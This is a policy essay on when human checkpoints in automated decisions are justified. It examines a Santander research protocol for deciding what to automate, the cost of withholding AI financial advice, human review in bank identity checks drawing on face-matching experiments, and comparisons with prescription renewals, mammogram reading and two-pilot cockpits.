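Crashes are also much easier to count than bad decisions. Waymo can compare its record with that of human drivers because crashes by either can be counted from police reports, injuries and airbag deployments. A bank has no comparable record of the applications it wrongly refused, whether an AI or a person made the decision.

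Finally, crashes harm the airlines themselves. McLucas and colleagues thought airlines and manufacturers had strong reasons not to remove a necessary crew member, because accidents would frighten away passengers and could kill the companies' own executives. By contrast, a bank's executives are unlikely to be among the people it wrongly refuses.

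## How to tell a justified plateau from stagnation

There is no agreed test for whether a halt in automation is still justified. A MongoDB technology executive writes in The Business Times that no single formula can show whether a human checkpoint works, and that banks will need evidence of where people catch serious problems and where they only add delay. Researchers at the Spanish bank Santander have published the closest thing to a formal test. It covers several risks that firms often overlook, but it doesn't measure how often the staff or the AI make mistakes.

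### A formal protocol from a bank's researchers

*When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026) argues that firms usually decide whether to automate by comparing costs, and so miss damage that appears more slowly. For example, staff take unwritten knowledge with them when they leave, and the firm copes less well when its systems fail. A later law may also force the firm to bring people back, and customers may stop trusting it. The paper's protocol takes a role through five gates in order and stops at the first one the role fails.

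| Gate | What the firm assesses | Needed to pass | If the role fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Net benefit, by default the cost saving | At least 15% | Preserve: a person keeps the job |
| 2 | Loss of unwritten knowledge | Below 0.70 | Preserve |
| 3 | Loss of resilience | Below 0.70 | Preserve |
| 4 | Exposure to regulation | Below 0.70 | Hybrid: AI acts, a person supervises |
| 5 | Loss of trust | Below 0.70 | Augment: AI assists, a person decides |
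| Final check | Weighted average of the four risks | Below 0.60 | Hybrid |

Each risk score runs from 0 to 1 and combines three parts. For unwritten knowledge the formula is

risk = 0.4 × (1 − *κ*) + 0.3 × *IR* + 0.3 × *CM*

where *κ* is how much of the job someone could write down, *IR* is how hard the expertise would be to rebuild, and *CM* is how much damage an error could do. A job that needs five years' experience and a lot of judgement might have values of 0.41, 0.44 and 0.64. Its risk is then 0.56, so it passes. The final check exists for roles that narrowly pass everything. A role that scores 0.65 on all four risks clears every gate but fails on the average.

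Rodríguez Arias and colleagues apply the protocol to four hypothetical roles inside a company. Automation would halve the cost of each, so a firm that looked only at cost would automate them all. The protocol permits automating only invoice entry. People still sort urgent system failures, because the company would otherwise have no manual fallback, and review major software designs, because a few experts hold the required knowledge. AI may assist with coaching managers, but a person stays in charge.

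The protocol also covers whole processes. If fully automated steps take up at least 80% of the handling time and no regulation requires a person at any step, the firm gets a warning about "automation debt". The warning is useful because a series of sensible small decisions can leave nobody able to run the process by hand. But the firm gets no warning if regulation requires a person at even one step, including a person who signs whatever the system produces. It still gets the warning if it has a voluntary checkpoint that works well.

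### What the protocol leaves out

The firm fills in 40 fields about each role, including how much damage an error would do, but none records how often the staff or the AI get cases wrong. A role would therefore get the same risk scores whether the staff made ten times as many errors as the AI or the reverse. The firm may count better quality as a benefit at the first gate if it can put a price on it, but the form has fields only for the two costs.

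One input seems to count in the wrong direction. A role whose staff already spot new kinds of threat gets a lower resilience risk than a role whose staff do not, although removing staff who spot these threats would seem to reduce protection more. This input alone can move the resilience score by about 0.17.

The protocol has firms re-examine automated roles every quarter and preserved roles every year, whereas many real checkpoints have no review dates. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues also propose projecting each score up to five years ahead, though their software does not do this yet. By default, the risk from lost knowledge rises by 0.03 a year, the regulatory risk rises by 0.05, the resilience risk falls by 0.02, and the risk to trust stays the same. Sorting system failures would go from 0.82 to 0.72 in five years and still fail. The design reviews and the coaching would also fail, so the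 projections would give the company no reason to reopen any of the three, however good AI became.

The weights and thresholds come from discussions within the research group and are not Santander policy. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues show that the results for their four roles hold under moderate changes to the thresholds, but this tests only the arithmetic. They are now comparing the protocol with past automation decisions whose outcomes are known, and have no results yet.

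### The cost of halting too long

Apart from the cost saving at the first gate, everything in the protocol counts against automation. The protocol leaves out the people who wait longer, pay more or go without a service because a firm keeps a person involved in each case.

Financial advice in Britain suggests how large that cost could be. Only about 9% of consumers take regulated advice. Mills also reports that about 900,000 people have no bank account and that £300 billion sits in accounts paying little interest. If AI advice led savers to move that money to accounts paying one percentage point more, they would gain £3 billion a year, much of it at the banks' expense.

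Keeping human advisers in the process explains only part of the advice gap. The gap existed long before AI could give advice, many people do not need advice, and some would ignore it. But halting automation at regulated firms does not stop people from using AI. About 26% of British adults trust general-purpose chatbots for financial advice, and few realise that the formal routes to compensation do not cover advice from chatbots. For many people, the realistic alternative to a bank's automated adviser is a chatbot or no advice at all.

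A firm or regulator can also remove the person too soon. Suppose an automated adviser would serve a million people who now get no advice. It would leave 950,000 of them £200 better off and give the other 50,000 bad advice that costs them £1,000 each. The gains would come to £190 million and the losses to £50 million, so keeping the service off the market would cost the public a net £140 million.

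The 50,000 people who lose out if the regulator allows the service can show what they lost, and journalists and lawyers will help them, whereas the 950,000 who would have benefited never find out what they missed if the regulator blocks it. A cautious official is therefore more likely to block a service for too long than to allow it too soon. A firm may have the opposite bias if it keeps the savings from automation while its customers bear the losses.

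The overall gain does not make it fair to harm the 50,000. However, a regulator could require the firm to compensate them in full, and if the firm could pay this from its fees, the public would still be £140 million better off. A regulator that can enforce compensation has less reason to keep a person involved in every case.

### Seven questions about a checkpoint

The following questions draw on the Santander protocol and the evidence on human review, cost, law and competition. No regulator has adopted them as a set, and nobody has tested whether they lead to better decisions.

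1. Which risk does the checkpoint reduce, and has anyone measured the reduction? "Patient safety" is too vague to measure, but a hospital can count renewals of drugs that patients should have stopped taking.
2. Has anyone compared the AI and the person together with the AI alone and with people alone, on the same cases?
3. How severe are the errors, and can anyone undo them? Zheng and colleagues point out that a programmer can reverse an AI agent's changes to stored code, but an engineer may be unable to reverse commands that an agent has sent to a chemical plant.
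4. What does the halt cost people who go unserved?
5. Who gains from the halt, and do they also decide whether it continues?
6. Do the reviewers still have the skills that the checkpoint depends on, and does anyone test them?
7. What evidence would end the halt, and on what date will someone examine it?

Where the reason for a checkpoint is to prevent harm, it is worth keeping if

harm prevented > harm added + cost of review + benefits withheld

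The harm added includes the harm done when the reviewer overturns correct decisions, and the benefits withheld are those lost by people who go unserved. Organisations often have only rough estimates of these quantities. They should trust the estimates less if whoever made them stands to gain from the result, or if nobody has tested the reviewers recently.

A new checkpoint can be reasonable before anyone has measured its effect, because somebody has to collect the evidence. The organisation should set a date for examining the checkpoint's effect. Without a date, the checkpoint can easily remain untested for decades, which would be stagnation even if the checkpoint were useful.

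### Identity checks at banks

Banks have to verify new customers' identities. Someone who opens an account on a phone typically photographs her passport and her face. Software compares the two pictures and looks for signs of forgery, and an employee may then approve the result. European Banking Authority (EBA) officials want banks to keep some human oversight even though the technology to fully automate these checks exists.

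The risks are that an impostor may use a stolen or forged passport and that the software may turn away an honest customer. The EBA's head of digital finance also wants bankers to be able to explain to customers and regulators how AI reached a result, according to a Bloomberg report in The Business Times.

Whether human approval reduces these risks is much less clear. EBA's *A careless use of innovative compliance products can lead to money laundering* (2025) reports that over half of the serious compliance failures in its database involved improper use of compliance technology. EBA blames a lack of expertise, poor governance and insufficient oversight. This is a good reason to employ people who understand the software, but weak evidence for having someone approve each customer, because the figure does not show whether banks that used such tools had such failures more often than banks that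 did not.

Face-matching experiments suggest that routine approval could do harm. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, asked 129 Americans whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. Participants were right 65.3% of the time alone and 78.9% after seeing the answer from a simulated recognition system. The system alone was right 92.3% of the time, and the participants knew this. Their score with its help means they rejected at least one in seven of its correct answers. Its wrong answers also made them less accurate than they had been alone.

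Half of the pairs in that experiment showed two different people, far more than a bank would see. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*, cut the share to 10% and used the real output of a system that made no errors on the 160 pairs. They told the 110 participants that the system had been over 99.9% accurate on similar tests. No participant got every pair right, although they could have done so by always following the system. Participants who saw only the system's verdict were more inclined to declare a match, and so to miss impostors, than those who also saw its similarity rating for the faces. A bank that keeps a reviewer should therefore probably show her the rating.

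The participants in both experiments were members of the public, but experience may not help much. Mueller and colleagues cite studies in which passport officers and notaries did no better than untrained people, although specialist facial examiners did much better. According to *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, people's ability ranges from barely better than guessing to almost always right. A bank could test applicants for the job and then keep testing its reviewers by including known impostors among the cases they check.

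Neither experiment included forged images. *Publication of the requirement rule set for remote identity verification service providers*, from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, lists dangers specific to remote checks, including deepfakes, masks and mass repeated attempts. Software that compares genuine photographs almost perfectly might still accept a fake video, and so might an employee. An employee who sees one application at a time also cannot notice that the same face has applied 300 times under different names. A team that looks for patterns across applications would be more likely to notice.

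People would probably help most by reviewing the applications that software refuses, as an invented example shows. A bank receives 100,000 applications, 100 of them from impostors. Its software stops 95 impostors but also refuses 500 honest people. If an employee reviews every accepted application and wrongly rejects 1% of the honest ones, she turns away 994 people and catches at most five impostors. That is worthwhile only if missing an impostor is at least about 200 times as bad as refusing an honest customer. If she reviews the refusals instead, she reads 595 files and could correct 500 mistakes.

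The ratio of 200 to 1 is not absurd, because a criminal can move a lot of money through one account and the bank may never get it back. But the bank can reduce the damage by limiting new accounts to small payments for the first few weeks. Wrongful refusals are easier to reverse, provided the customer can reach someone who can change the decision.

People without standard documents would probably lose most if banks removed staff from identity checks entirely. *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* gives two reasons to keep people involved: they can recognise when automated matching is unsuitable and handle cases where it fails. Some of Britain's 900,000 people without bank accounts may need that help, though the figure does not show how many failed an identity check. For routine applicants, employee approval mainly adds cost and delay.

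The parties to the decision have interests on both sides. Banks save money by cutting staff, and unions want to protect jobs. Supervisors will get the blame for a money-laundering scandal but probably not for slow account opening. These interests don't make their arguments wrong, but they are a reason to want figures from someone with no stake in the outcome.

The European Union's 2024 anti-money-laundering regulation will let a bank use AI to decide whether to accept or refuse a customer only if the decision is subject to "meaningful human intervention". The customer will also be able to ask for an explanation and challenge the result. These requirements apply from 10 July 2027, according to A&L Goodbody's *AMLA consults on draft RTS on CDD measures and triggers*. The article does not specify whether a person must approve every decision.

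On this evidence, banks have good reasons to keep people for refusals, unusual documents and the search for new kinds of fraud. Having someone approve every clear match looks unjustified unless a bank can show that its reviewers outperform the software. The oversight that the EBA officials want is compatible with that division of work, but in their reported remarks they name no evidence or date that would end the oversight. Supervisors could ask banks to test software alone, staff alone and both together on the same applications, including deepfakes, by July 2028. Banks should repeat the test when the task changes. EBF, the European banks' trade association, wants banks to keep their current remote methods until the EU's new digital identity tools are in place, and those tools might make comparing photographs less important.

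### Prescriptions, mammograms and pilots

The same questions give different answers in three cases where more evidence is available.

| Plateau | Best reason for it | Main weakness | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor approves every AI prescription renewal in Utah | Too few reviewed cases to rule out rare serious errors | No error rate agreed in advance, and the pilot may be too small to finish the first phase | Justified for now, but at risk of stagnation |
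| At least one radiologist reads every mammogram | No trial has yet tested AI clearing women alone within a screening programme | Past scans suggest that AI could clear many at little risk | Justified while someone is preparing a trial |
| Two pilots fly every airliner | Nothing has been shown to replace the second pilot's cross-checks or cover for a sick colleague | Unions would accept no evidence for a smaller crew | Justified, with a European decision due in 2030 |

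The harm a halt causes matters a great deal. A second pilot adds little to the price of a ticket, so passengers lose little if regulators wait too long. In Utah, many adults have no regular doctor, and a long delay could leave some of them without medicine they need.

### Dignity, trust and other things that are hard to count

One objection is that any test based on measurement will favour automation, because organisations can easily count minutes and errors but struggle to measure the value of being heard by another person. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues try to include this value by scoring trust, and an adviser in a bank branch gets 0.90, enough to keep a person in charge. But much of the score reflects the bank's brand, staff morale and the number of employees in the role, and a bank with 50 advisers doesn't owe its customers more respect than a bank with five.

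The objection is right that some reasons do not belong in a calculation of harm, but a firm can still state and check them. If a bank keeps a credit officer because applicants deserve a hearing, it can record how many of them spoke to her, for how long, and whether she had the power to change the decision. If nobody spoke to her, the bank is not giving applicants the hearing it says they deserve, regardless of how much a hearing matters.

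It also helps to ask whether better AI would remove the reason for keeping people involved. Fourati, Schütze and colleagues (2026), in *The Boundaries of Automation*, distinguish three grounds for human participation. First, people may be able to do something the AI cannot, though this is likely to become less true over time. Second, they may value taking part for its own sake, learn from it or remain accountable for the result, and these reasons can outlast any improvement in AI. Third, the goal may take shape only during the work. For example, a woman planning her retirement may not know how much risk she can stand until she has seen several plans.

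Fourati and colleagues consider the last of these the strongest ground for lasting participation, and it seems convincing for financial advice. But the goals taking shape are the customer's, and she could work them out with an AI, so the argument supports giving her time and control more than it supports having a bank employee approve the plan. It doesn't apply to identity checks, because whether the applicant is the person in the passport is already a settled fact.

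### Choosing the measurements

Another objection is that firms can choose the measurements that give the answer they want. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues call this "outcome-shopping" and propose that someone sign and date every change to a weight or threshold. That would help an auditor see what a bank had changed, but a bank can also get a different answer without changing a weight or threshold.

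Consider the decision to accept or refuse a bank customer in Spain, where the new EU regulation will require human intervention. Give the task the highest possible regulatory risk on every input except two: it is not a credit decision, and the bank has to estimate what it would cost to bring people back. The score is then

0.58 + 0.2 × (estimated cost ÷ €500,000)

An estimate of €400,000 gives a score of 0.74, which fails the regulatory gate, so the bank must keep a supervisor. An estimate of €200,000 gives 0.66, which passes. If the other risks also score low, the protocol would then allow the bank to automate a decision that legally requires human involvement.

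Organisations can choose measurements that favour keeping or removing a checkpoint. A professional body could count every disagreement with the AI as an AI error, even when its own members were wrong. A supplier could count a match with any one of several reviewers as agreement, as Doctronic appears to have done in Utah.

Both sides would find this harder if they had to agree on the measure and the pass mark before seeing any results, and if an outside evaluator chose the test cases. The evaluator should also publish the errors made by people, by the AI and by the two together, so that readers can weigh them for themselves. For example, they could check whether the checkpoint is still worth keeping if a missed cancer is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, or only five times as bad.
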